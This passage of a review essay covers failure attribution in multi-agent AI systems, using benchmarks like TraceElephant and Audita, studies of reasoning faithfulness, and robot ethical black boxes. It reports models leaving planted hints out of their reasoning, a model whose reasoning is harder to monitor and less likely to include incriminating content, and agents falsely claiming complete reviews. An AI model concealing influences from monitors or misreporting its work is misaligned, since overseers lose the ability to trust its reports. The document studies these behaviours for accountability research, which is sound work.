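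Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to act as judges. In one format the judge read the whole log at once, in another it read step by step until it found the error, and in a third it repeatedly chose the half of the log it thought contained the error. Du and Chen report that the best published accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. Wang and colleagues' figures for random guessing average about 24% for the agent and 14% for the step across the 184 logs, so the judges were much better than chance at naming the agent but no better at finding the step.

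Some of the difficulty came from the logs, which record what the agents produced but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reviewed all 184 logs and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. A warehouse log with the same gap would show the cart driving into the zone, but not whether it had received a warning first.

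### Recording what each agent received

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark without this gap. They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, but they treat its planning and tool-use modules as separate components. A small program between the agents and their language model copied every request and reply, so nobody had to change the agents.

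For each run, the record holds the task, the list of agents with their instructions and tools, and the system's design documents and code. For each step, it holds the agent's identity, everything the agent received, what it produced, and the raw log of any tool it used. Each run also comes with a working copy of the system so researchers can rerun it.

Three experienced developers labelled the failures, assigning each one to the earliest point at which it became inevitable. Under this rule, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, the verifier is responsible, because the run could still have recovered until then. When the developers worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

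This rule seems to point to the checker in the warehouse. But every step in TraceElephant is something a component did, so a checker that never ran would have no step to label.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record to see how much accuracy fell. These are the results for a version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, that could look up individual steps as it worked:

| What the model could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
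|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No information about the run as a whole | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

According to the paper's summary, full records improve accuracy by up to 76%. That is a relative gain, from 0.17 to 0.30, or 13 percentage points. Even with the full record, the model named the wrong step 70% of the time. The comparison is still a fair test of how much a missing field reduces accuracy, because only the record changed. It gives experimental support to Ezell and colleagues' advice to log every component's inputs as well as its outputs.

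Accuracy also depended on when the error occurred. In Magentic-One's runs, the model found the decisive step in 52% of cases when that step fell in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it fell in the first third. Early mistakes are often planning errors, such as splitting a task badly, and may have no visible effect until much later. An accident that began when a manager marked a delivery urgent could be hard to trace for the same reason.

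### What replay added

Because each run came with a working system, Chen and colleagues could also test a form of counterfactual replay. The model first proposed up to three suspect steps and described what should have happened at each. The system then ran again up to a suspect step, where the researchers' software changed the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected error. If the next three steps went as expected, this counted as evidence that the model had identified the right step.

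Replay raised accuracy in identifying the responsible step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures, and in identifying the responsible agent from 65.9% to 66.7%. These gains are small, but the test was also limited. Chen and colleagues stopped the replays after three steps because many runs would have failed later for other reasons, so they checked whether the agent's behaviour improved, not whether the task would have succeeded. To establish an actual cause, investigators would have to replay the episode through to its outcome.

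### When experts name different steps

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with a benchmark called MP-Bench. Three specialists with five to more than ten years of experience in AI, hired after interviews and trial tasks, independently read the same 289 logs. They marked every step that helped cause the failure, and wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total.

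Only 16.2% of the steps that any specialist marked were marked by all three, while 27.8% were marked by two and 56.1% by one. Some of the disagreement comes from different views of how to do the task. One specialist may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The specialists could also mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict one would mark small slips that a lenient one ignored. TraceElephant used a rule for choosing one step, which probably made it easier to agree, but its developers could have chosen a different rule.

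In an example from Wang and colleagues, either of two agents could reasonably be held responsible for a failure. The task requires a place within a five-minute walk. The agent in charge notes this limit at step 14, the web-browsing agent overlooks it at step 16, and the failure becomes visible at step 19. The agent in charge may also be at fault because it may not have passed the limit on clearly. Du and Chen found a similar problem in Who&When, where in 58.7% of the logs a verifier or coordinating agent stayed silent while the decisive error happened and was not labelled as the responsible agent.

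Therefore, In and colleagues rank steps by how many specialists marked them, and score a model by how closely its ranking matches the specialists'. They ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often it picked them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs from hand-designed teams and 0.79 on the short logs from automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guessing. Mixing models from OpenAI and Anthropic raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

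They conclude that earlier studies found models weak at this task because the benchmarks were flawed, not because the models lacked ability. The evidence does not fully support this. Their score gives partial credit, so it cannot be compared directly with the percentage of correct steps, and they used newer models than Who&When did. Their argument for accepting several answers is stronger. A single label is good enough for an engineer deciding what to inspect first, but an insurer who used one for the cart and the arm would charge only one of the two makers.

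### Rebuilding causal links from a log

Who&When's logs are plain sequences of text, so a judge has to infer which step affected which. Wang and colleagues try to make these links explicit with a method called CHIEF, in which a language model does the following:

1. It divides the log into subtasks and summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then links the subtasks, agents and steps that depended on one another.
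2. It writes a test for each subtask, covering the goal, the conditions that had to hold beforehand, the key evidence and what would count as success. Working backwards from the end, it looks for subtasks that failed their tests, then for the agents and steps responsible.
3. It asks whether each suspect step received good input. If the input was already wrong, it follows the links back to where the error began. It ignores errors that the team later corrected.

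With DeepSeek-V3.2, CHIEF named the right agent in about 77% of the 184 logs. It found the right step in 52.0% of the logs from automatically assembled teams and 29.3% of the longer logs from Magentic-One. CHIEF did slightly worse overall with other models. On Magentic-One's logs, it found the right step in 24.1% of cases with GPT-5.2, 27.6% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 29.3% with Gemini 3 Flash.

These results are far above the original 14.2%, but CHIEF is not clearly the best method. GraphTracer, which uses a small model trained for the task, came within three percentage points of it on every measure. The gap was 0.7 points on Magentic-One's steps, less than one log out of 58. The FAMAS method found more of those steps, 41.4%, by replaying each task repeatedly, but it used about eight times as much text.

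To divide up a task, CHIEF also looked at worked solutions to similar tasks from the same collections as Who&When's tasks. Wang and colleagues excluded the solution to the task being analysed, but few warehouses will have a library of solved accidents for an investigator to consult. The links are also guesses, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invented link could lead to a wrong diagnosis. CHIEF would be more useful for old logs than for new systems, because engineers can have the agents in a new system record the links as they go.

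### A record built for attribution

Du and Chen designed Audita to collect those links during the run. Each message carries its author, its content, the identifiers of the messages it acts on, its intended effect, and a digital signature. The system rejects a command that cites no messages, and recipients acknowledge each delivery. At regular intervals, a recorder seals the messages so that outsiders can detect later changes. A signed message takes 393 bytes, and the record of a whole incident in their tests took 118 kilobytes.

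The operator must also register duties in advance, such as the checker's duty to send a halt within a set time after a sensor detects a person. A missing halt then appears in the analysis as a separate event. A program must be able to check whether an agent met each duty from the messages the agent sent and received, without knowing the outcome.

After an incident, the operator defines the outcome in terms of recorded facts, for example that a machine came within half a metre of a person. Audita then works through five stages:

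1. It checks the signatures and seals, and sets aside any message that fails.
2. It follows the citations back from the outcome to find the messages that could have led to it.
3. It drops commands whose effects never arrived, such as an order that an interlock blocked.
4. It finds the actual causes among the rest and gives each agent a degree of responsibility.
5. It replays the episode without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin set in advance.

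The verdict on each agent has four parts, modeled on negligence law: its duties, whether it breached them, whether it was a cause, and how serious the harm was. Audita calls an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and was a cause. In the warehouse, the checker is culpable because it breached its duty to halt the machines and was a cause with degree 1. The cart and the arm were also causes, each with degree 1/2, but they are classed as involved and not culpable if they followed valid orders and had no duty to detect people themselves.

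Replay is exact only if the models, software and random choices are fixed. Even then, replays must run one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several together can change how the computer rounds numbers. Many companies rent their language models from a provider and can't meet these conditions. Audita then runs both versions many times and compares how often the harm occurs. It reports a cause only if the observed fall in risk is at least

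δ + 2√(ln(4/α)/(2n)),

where δ is the required margin, n is the number of replays of each version, and α is the largest acceptable chance of wrongly reporting a cause. With α at 5% and 100 replays of each version, the observed fall has to exceed δ by about 0.30. With 1,000 replays, the excess drops to about 0.09. Investigators could therefore confirm a decisive cause, such as a halt that stops the machines in 70% of runs, fairly cheaply, but a cause that raised the risk only slightly would take many more runs.

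### The test on arithmetic problems

Du and Chen first tried Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner passed each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers under a registered rule, and a verifier checked the result. The main model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, released in 2024. They ran 1,440 problems in three sets and deliberately introduced some errors. They then used replay to establish the causes of the 145 bad outcomes they analysed.

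In 138 of the 145 cases, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes. The solver made a mistake, and the aggregator let it through by breaking its rule. The paper reports the share as 95–98%, but in one set it was 43 of 47, or 91%. A judge that can name only one agent would therefore miss at least one responsible agent in nearly every case.

To score each method, Du and Chen add up the differences between the degrees it reports and the true ones, so 0 is a perfect score:

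| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge reading the whole log | 0.589 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, told the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, not told the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita's error was about a quarter of the judge's. Audita did slightly better without the correct answers because of how Du and Chen define the ground truth. Under their definition, a solver that follows all its duties but gets a wrong answer has made an honest error and is not culpable. When Audita has the answer key, it marks the solver culpable anyway.

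Much of Audita's lead also comes from how the correct answers were defined. Without information about duties, Audita did no better than removing one step at a time, so its whole advantage over that method came from knowing the duties that determined the correct answers. An engineer who only wanted to find the solver that miscalculated might be satisfied with a judge that Du and Chen mark as wrong. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Shapley value was more accurate than Audita, with an error of 0.041 compared with Audita's 0.111.

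### Simulated robot accidents

For physical accidents, Du and Chen created CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. Most of its patterns come from 42 public records of real robot accidents, largely from American safety agencies. The simulation is deterministic, so the researchers could establish the true causes by removing commands and running it again. The table gives each method's error on five patterns:

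| Pattern | Judge | Removing one step | Shapley value | Audita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two commands would have caused the harm | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Same messages, but a lock blocked one command | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| A halt stopped one command, and a later one caused the harm | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Nobody sent a required halt | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Several agents passed on one agent's error | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |

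The top two rows correspond to the two versions of the warehouse accident, one where both machines enter and one where an interlock stops the cart. The messages are identical in both, so a judge that reads only messages has to give the same answer. It named one agent each time, which was nearly always right when a lock had blocked the other command but always incomplete when both commands took effect. Audita could tell the cases apart because its record showed which commands had taken effect.

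A further test used 74 accidents of a kind common in fatal cases, in which a machine starts up during maintenance because nobody first sent the required halt command. All the commands that were sent followed the rules. Audita blamed only the agent that failed to send the halt. Unless the prompt listed that agent as a suspect, the judges blamed an innocent one in 67–100% of runs. An investigator who gives a language model a list of suspects should therefore include everyone who had a duty to act, even those who don't appear in the log.

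The most worrying result for the judges came from 300 incidents in which no agent was at fault. The prompt allowed them to answer "NONE", but they blamed an agent every time in all three formats, while Audita blamed none. Models newer than Qwen2.5-72B may make this error less often, but an operator would be wise to test a judge on no-fault incidents before relying on it.

Audita's perfect scores, an error of 0, are good evidence that it calculates its definition of responsibility correctly. Du and Chen wrote the program that calculates the true answers separately from Audita, and comparing the two exposed a fault in Audita's handling of halt commands that caused harm through their timing. But both programs apply the same definition, so the scores are no evidence that a court or an injured worker would accept it.

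The accident records also support some patterns better than others. Of the 42 records, 11 involve a failure to carry out a safety duty, and one involves an error passed along a chain of agents. None involves two commands that would each have been enough to cause the harm, a pattern (the cart and the arm) that Du and Chen took from law and philosophy. Chains may become more common as companies connect more agents, but past accidents can't confirm this.

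### Forged, deleted and missing evidence

Du and Chen next added forged entries to Audita's signed record and to an unsigned copy of the same messages. In the signed record, every forgery failed the checks and the verdict did not change. In the unsigned copy, the error rose to as much as 0.365, and the forgeries shifted the blame to an innocent agent in all 450 attempts.

Signatures can't prevent deletion, so Audita reports a range of degrees that covers every possible content of the missing messages. If someone deletes the order to the arm, the cart's degree becomes between 1/2 and 1, because the cart may have been the only cause. In 450 deletion tests, the range always included the true degree, and Audita always reported whose message was missing. These tests assume the recorder had sealed the messages before the deletions.

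An attacker may also be a member of the team with a valid key. In 600 simulated incidents, such insiders made an agent that had followed all its rules a genuine cause of the harm, with degree 1. Audita never found that agent culpable, and it always identified the attacker and the attacker's part in shifting the blame. Du and Chen point out that they derived these attacks from their own theorems, so the tests confirm that the software works as designed but don't cover everything a real attacker might try.

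A more ordinary problem is that agents can influence each other without leaving a message in the record. When the researchers moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but it did not overstate any agent's responsibility in any of 1,200 simulated incidents. Audita can therefore clear an agent only of responsibility for recorded activity.

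### What a record can and cannot prove

Du and Chen support the tests with five theorems, which assume that replay is exact, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key.

Two of the theorems show that Audita can never find an agent culpable unless the agent's own verified conduct broke a registered duty, whatever others do or claim. Du and Chen acknowledge that this follows almost directly from how Audita defines culpability. The guarantee also holds if attackers try to misuse the analysis that identifies who shifted the blame.

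A separate theorem for that analysis states that if insiders make a rule-following agent look more responsible than it would otherwise have been, replay can identify which of their actions did so. To run the analysis, investigators need a standard for how each insider should have behaved, preferably one that the operator registered before the incident.

Another theorem shows that if the sealed record proves an agent's degree of responsibility, deleting messages can make that degree uncertain but cannot clear the agent. The highest possible degree stays at least as high as before, and Audita reports what is missing. The operator therefore could not clear the planner by deleting its orders.

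The remaining theorem limits what any auditor, human or machine, can determine from the record alone. If honest errors are possible, no test for fault can both clear every agent that did its duty and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. Suppose the cart's classifier follows its procedure exactly and still reports that an occupied zone is empty. The test would have to clear the classifier because it did its duty, and also catch it because its wrong output led to the injury. To catch all such errors, the auditor would have to find out independently whether the zone was empty, which the record may not show.

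### How far the results carry over

The registered duties matter as much as the evidence. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the facts of each incident the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents. An operator that registers strict duties for the cart and vague ones for its own planner could therefore largely decide the verdict before an incident happens. The makers, the insurer and the regulator would need to agree on the duties in advance, and whoever gives a verdict should state which duties they applied.

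Computation time also limits the method. Audita took 0.92 seconds with eight possible causes and 62 seconds with 14. The time roughly doubles with each additional cause, so 20 causes would take about an hour and 30 would take about 47 days.

Audita is a preprint, and the same two researchers designed the method, the benchmark and the standard for correct answers. They have published their code and data, so others can check their work. They have not yet tested the method on physical robots or on a system in commercial use. The method also requires an outcome that happens at a definite moment, so it could not handle an injury that built up over months of repetitive work.

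Audita has no clear advantage on ordinary logs. Who&When's runs can't be replayed and have no signatures, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita that only reads the text. It named the right agent in 40.8% of the logs, while the three judge formats, using the same model, did so in 41.3% to 51.1%. It named the right step in 32.1% of the logs, compared with 25.5% to 33.7% for the judge formats.

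Even these baseline figures vary between papers. In Du and Chen's tests, a judge that read the whole log at once found the right step in about 47 of the 184 logs. Wang and colleagues report only 20 for the same method. The choice of model and the set-up can evidently matter as much as the method. Operators choosing an attribution tool would learn more from testing it on their own systems, with faults they had planted themselves, than from comparing published scores.

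## Experiments on whether agents' explanations are true and useful

Tracing a failure through hundreds of messages is slow. Investigators could save much of that work by asking each agent what it did and why, and an agent built on a language model will answer at length. The answer can replace a record only if it is faithful to what produced the decision. Faithfulness is separate from usefulness, which is whether the answer helps people judge correctly. The warehouse planner could give the regulator ten thousand lines of accurate calculations that nobody can follow, or a clear and convincing but false story about a faulty sensor. Researchers therefore test faithfulness and usefulness with different experiments.

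### Planting a hint in the input

The reasoning trace that a language model writes looks like an explanation, but researchers cannot yet reliably check it against the calculations inside the model. They get round the problem by planting a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the standard design:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with an added hint that favours a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
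3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researcher counts the hint as having changed the answer.
4. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Only the hint differs between the two runs, as in a small counterfactual replay, so the researcher knows one cause that a faithful explanation should mention.

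Anthropic used this design in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so length does not indicate honesty. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

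Young then tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. These figures do not prove progress since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

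The results also depend heavily on who does the judging. For the five hints that consisted of text, Young compared a judge that asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint with a method that first searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models:

| Hint | Judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had supposedly chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
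| Hidden data about the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint ranks as the most faithfully reported under one method and the second least under the other. The reasoning can include both a mention of the professor and a statement that the answer was worked out independently, yet still end at the professor's choice. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds that a keyword search alone gives an overall rate of 74.4% on the same cases. An investigator therefore can't look up a model's faithfulness rate and apply it to an accident. It would be better to test the model version involved with the kind of message that may have influenced it.

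A rough keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An operator that keeps only final answers would lose most of these acknowledgments, which supports Ezell and colleagues' advice to keep reasoning traces.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

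### What written reasoning is worth as evidence

Suppose the regulator suspects that the planner sent the cart into the zone because a manager had marked the delivery urgent. If the planner's reasoning mentions the urgent label, investigators have a lead they can test by replaying the episode without the label. Investigators learn less if the reasoning doesn't mention the label.

If a planner's reasoning doesn't mention a label, the label is less likely to have affected the decision. The size of the drop depends on the faithfulness rate, which is the share of real influences that the reasoning acknowledges. Suppose the other evidence puts the probability that the label mattered at 0.5, and the planner never cites a label that had no effect. At a faithfulness rate of 70%, the omission lowers the probability to (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5), or about 0.23. At a rate of 25%, like Claude 3.7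 Sonnet's, the probability drops only to about 0.43, so the regulator would be wrong to clear the manager because of the omission.

Written reasoning can still be informative when it is incomplete, and investigators have used it, including after the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. But it may be getting less informative. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

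OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. After an accident, reasoning with nothing suspicious in it would be weaker evidence in Astra's favour than in Sol's.

Later models may leave investigators even less reasoning to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. They fear that other companies will extend the technique until people cannot follow a model's reasoning at all. Investigators would then have to work from inputs, outputs and actions.

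### Final reports on unfinished work

Claims about actions are easier to check than claims about reasons, because they can be compared directly with a log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had done it. They compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. The model could take in all the files at once, and the researchers neither broke any tools nor told the agents to hide anything. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

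Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The final report falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in only 19.6%. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

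Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models 1,200 more times, either requiring or forbidding them to delegate parts of the review to other agents. With delegation, the models read more files, but when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher with delegation than without it, possibly because the lead agent repeats what its helpers told it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges its Opus 5 model can pass on such claims without verifying them. In the warehouse, the planner's statement that the checker approved a plan should therefore be treated as weaker evidence than the checker's own signed approval.

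The percentages won't apply to every job. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. They also used a language model to classify the reports. But the finding that agents left files unread comes directly from the logs. Without them, users would have had only the reports.

### Asking the agent what is missing

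An operator might try to improve agents' reports by giving them a form with a space for unresolved problems. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested this with 100 invented logs. In each log, an agent sent a database query that never returned, and a user then asked a question that only the missing result could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol read each log and replied.

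Without further instructions, 73 of the 100 replies did not mention the missing result. Adding a request to be honest reduced this to 9, although 83 replies still gave an answer based on older data, with a caveat. The form had much less effect, as 70 replies still left out the missing result. The form omitted it in all 70 of those cases and mentioned it only in the 30 where the reply did too, so it disclosed nothing that the reply had left out.

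Yet in a preliminary check, when Rocchia asked directly whether any query had failed to return data, the model answered correctly for all 110 logs. This supports the debate phase that Cranefield and Oren describe, because a specific follow-up question can reveal what a general request does not. But the questioner has to know what to ask, and the log that prompts the question already shows a query with no result. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of gap. The form also comes from software that Rocchia wrote, though he published his plan before running the tests.

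An agent's answers about its general habits are less reliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to describe their typical behaviour on 23 points, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements. Their answers only partly matched how they behaved on everyday tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, finds mixed evidence that models have any special access to their own internal states, and limited access at best. To learn how the checker handles a late badge signal, the operator should send it late signals and record what it does.

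### Whether explanations improve people's judgment

Studies with human participants usually test whether an explanation helps people predict what agents will do. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) recruited 116 people through university mailing lists to answer questions about simulated search-and-rescue robots that had learned their behaviour by trial and error. One set of explanations came from a method designed for single agents and often missed the need for cooperation, such as a drone needing a ground robot to rescue a victim. The other set included the cooperation and left out irrelevant details. The researchers also compared charts of the robots' behaviour with animations.

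*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) studies robots that each act only on what they can observe nearby, so the order of some tasks is uncertain, like the order of Lamport's concurrent events. The explanations use "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those that are not. For example, a robot may need to finish task B before two others can start task C. The paper also tests a joint summary of the robots' plans against separate summaries for each robot.

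Participants rated each version on seven qualities, including satisfaction, completeness and trust. The effect size d is the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation, and researchers commonly call 0.8 large:

| Comparison | Participants | Correct answers | d | Qualities rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts or animations (2022) | 116 | 1.8 or 0.9 out of 2 | 1.5 | 1 of 7 |
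| With or without cooperation (2022) | 116 | 5.2 or 2.3 out of 6 | 2.0 | 7 of 7 |
| Joint or separate summaries (2025) | 20 | 4.25 or 3.1 out of 6 | 0.96 | 1 of 7 |
| With or without uncertain conditions (2025) | 21 | More correct on all three types of question | 2.16–2.96 | 7 of 7 |

People's ratings were a poor guide to how much they had understood. Participants answered twice as many questions correctly with charts as with animations, but their trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly. In the comparison of summaries, participants learned their scores before giving their ratings, yet they rated the more helpful summary higher only on completeness. So if an operator reports that its supervisors trust the agents' explanations, it has not shown that they understand the agents.

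The effects are large partly because the alternatives left out information participants needed. In the 2022 study, the published statistics suggest that the analysis treated each answer as independent, although every participant gave several, which would overstate the certainty of the result. Both studies used small simulated scenes. When Boggess and colleagues applied their method to a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the explanation of when a task happens contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, so few supervisors could use it.

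Explanations helped less in *Explaining autonomous drones*, where users had to decide which of two drones suited a mission better. Explanations given after each decision had only a small effect on how well users learned to choose for themselves.

In experiments with simulated delivery drones, participants understood the drones better with explanations than without, but large amounts of detail eventually overwhelmed them, and filtering the explanations then helped. An operator that filters explanations for its supervisors should also store the unfiltered versions, because a detail that seemed unimportant during a shift may help explain an accident.

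None of these experiments asked participants to assign responsibility for an injury. Boggess and colleagues based their explanations on the robots' observed behaviour, so the explanations can correctly describe when robots tend to do something without identifying what caused a particular robot to do it on a particular day.

### Blaming the nearest person

A true explanation can still lead people to blame the wrong party. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) defines a "moral crumple zone" as a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. She studied several well-known accidents and their media coverage. Elish (2019) concludes that attention moved away from the automation, and from the people who exercised control through it, to operators with limited knowledge and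 power to act.

A few selected accidents can't establish how often this happens, and experiments only partly support the idea. Participants read about a hypothetical car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of the two drivers had made an error, participants put more blame on that driver, even if it was the machine. But when both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. This is a concern for accidents like the one in the warehouse, where people and machines may all have contributed. The result for shared cars may not carry over to cases where the human and the machine each act autonomously, because researchers know little about how people divide blame in those cases, as Meier, Wylie and Laham note in *Who's to Blame?*

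Suppose a technician was watching the warehouse on a screen and had a stop button. The planner might correctly state in its explanation that she did not press it. If the warning appeared on her screen 0.8 seconds before the cart hit the worker, she probably had no time to react, but a reader of the explanation would think she chose not to. The record should therefore include what the screen displayed and when, how many other alerts she was handling, and whether the button worked.

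### What investigators can check against a record

The checker's explanation of the accident could contain several kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| It sent a halt command | The sent message and the cart's signed receipt |
| The badge signal arrived too late | Its inputs, with their arrival times |
| It approved the plan because the zone was listed as empty | Replays with the zone listed as occupied |
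| The urgent label had no influence | Replays without the label |
| The zone really was empty | A camera image or a switch on the gate |
| It was trying to protect the worker | For a language model, no direct evidence |

Investigators can use a complete log to settle claims about messages and actions, but claims about reasons are harder to settle. If the checker is a belief–desire–intention program, investigators can compare its explanation with the beliefs and plan it stored at the time. If it is a language model, they need replays, which can show that an input made a difference but not how the model used it.

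Removing one input at a time can miss a real influence, for the same reason the but-for test fails for the cart and the arm. If the urgent label and the empty-zone report were each enough to make the checker approve the plan, investigators would have to remove both to see its decision change.

Investigators cannot check a language model's statement about its intentions against anything in the record. They don't need that statement if the verdict depends on duties, actions and effects, as it does in Audita.

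## Robot data recorders and staged accident investigations

Investigators can check a robot's actions and their effects only if the robot carries equipment that records them. Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems, which would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that nobody could establish responsibility without knowing this. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots that lacked a recorder. They called it "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

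In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) argue for data recorders in social robots, which interact directly with people in places such as homes and hospitals. Factory robots usually work behind barriers with trained operators, whereas a care robot may share a flat with someone who has had no training. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, they would record the sensor inputs, motor commands, joint positions, location, speech, battery and network status, and high-level decisions. They would also store both the raw sound of a spoken command and the text produced by the robot's speech recogniser, so that an investigator could tell whether the robot misheard an order or heard it correctly and still did the wrong thing.

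*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a log of the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the component responsible for its ethical reasoning, would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That is plausible if the governor follows written rules, but too strong if it is a neural network, because the log would hold thousands of numbers that nobody can yet reliably translate into reasons.

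The recorder's two purposes are also in tension. Winfield and colleagues explain that aviation investigators look for ways to prevent the next accident, and that the information they collect may not be used to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. People speak more openly under that rule. If the warehouse adopted it, the cart's maker might admit a known weakness in its classifier, but the insurer would need other evidence to divide the bill.

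### The draft standard, field by field

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published version 0.1 of an open standard for the recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* and invited comments. The standard lists the fields a log should contain and their format. It is narrower than IEEE 7001, a transparency standard whose draft set separate levels for rating how open a system is to accident investigators and to each of four other groups.

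A recorder holds one record about the robot, one about the log itself (the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest), and as many operating records as fit in its memory. Each record has a date, a time in milliseconds and a checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. These are the main fields:

| Subject | Fields | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Robot's name and manufacturer, a responsible person's contact details, recorder's name and version | Yes |
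| Further identity | Robot's version and serial number, operator | No |
| Time | Recorder's clock and robot's clock | Yes |
| Sensors | Touch, infrared, line following, rotation, acceleration, temperature, sound, camera images | No |
| Actuators | Value demanded and value reached | No |
| Conversation | Text commands and the robot's replies | No |
| Decisions | A numeric code, with a reason if there is one | No |
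| Condition | Battery level, WiFi status | No |
| Other | Fields the manufacturer defines | No |

Most fields are optional, presumably because robots differ so much in their equipment. An operating record with only its size, the times and a checksum would therefore conform, so a buyer would have to specify which optional fields it wanted.

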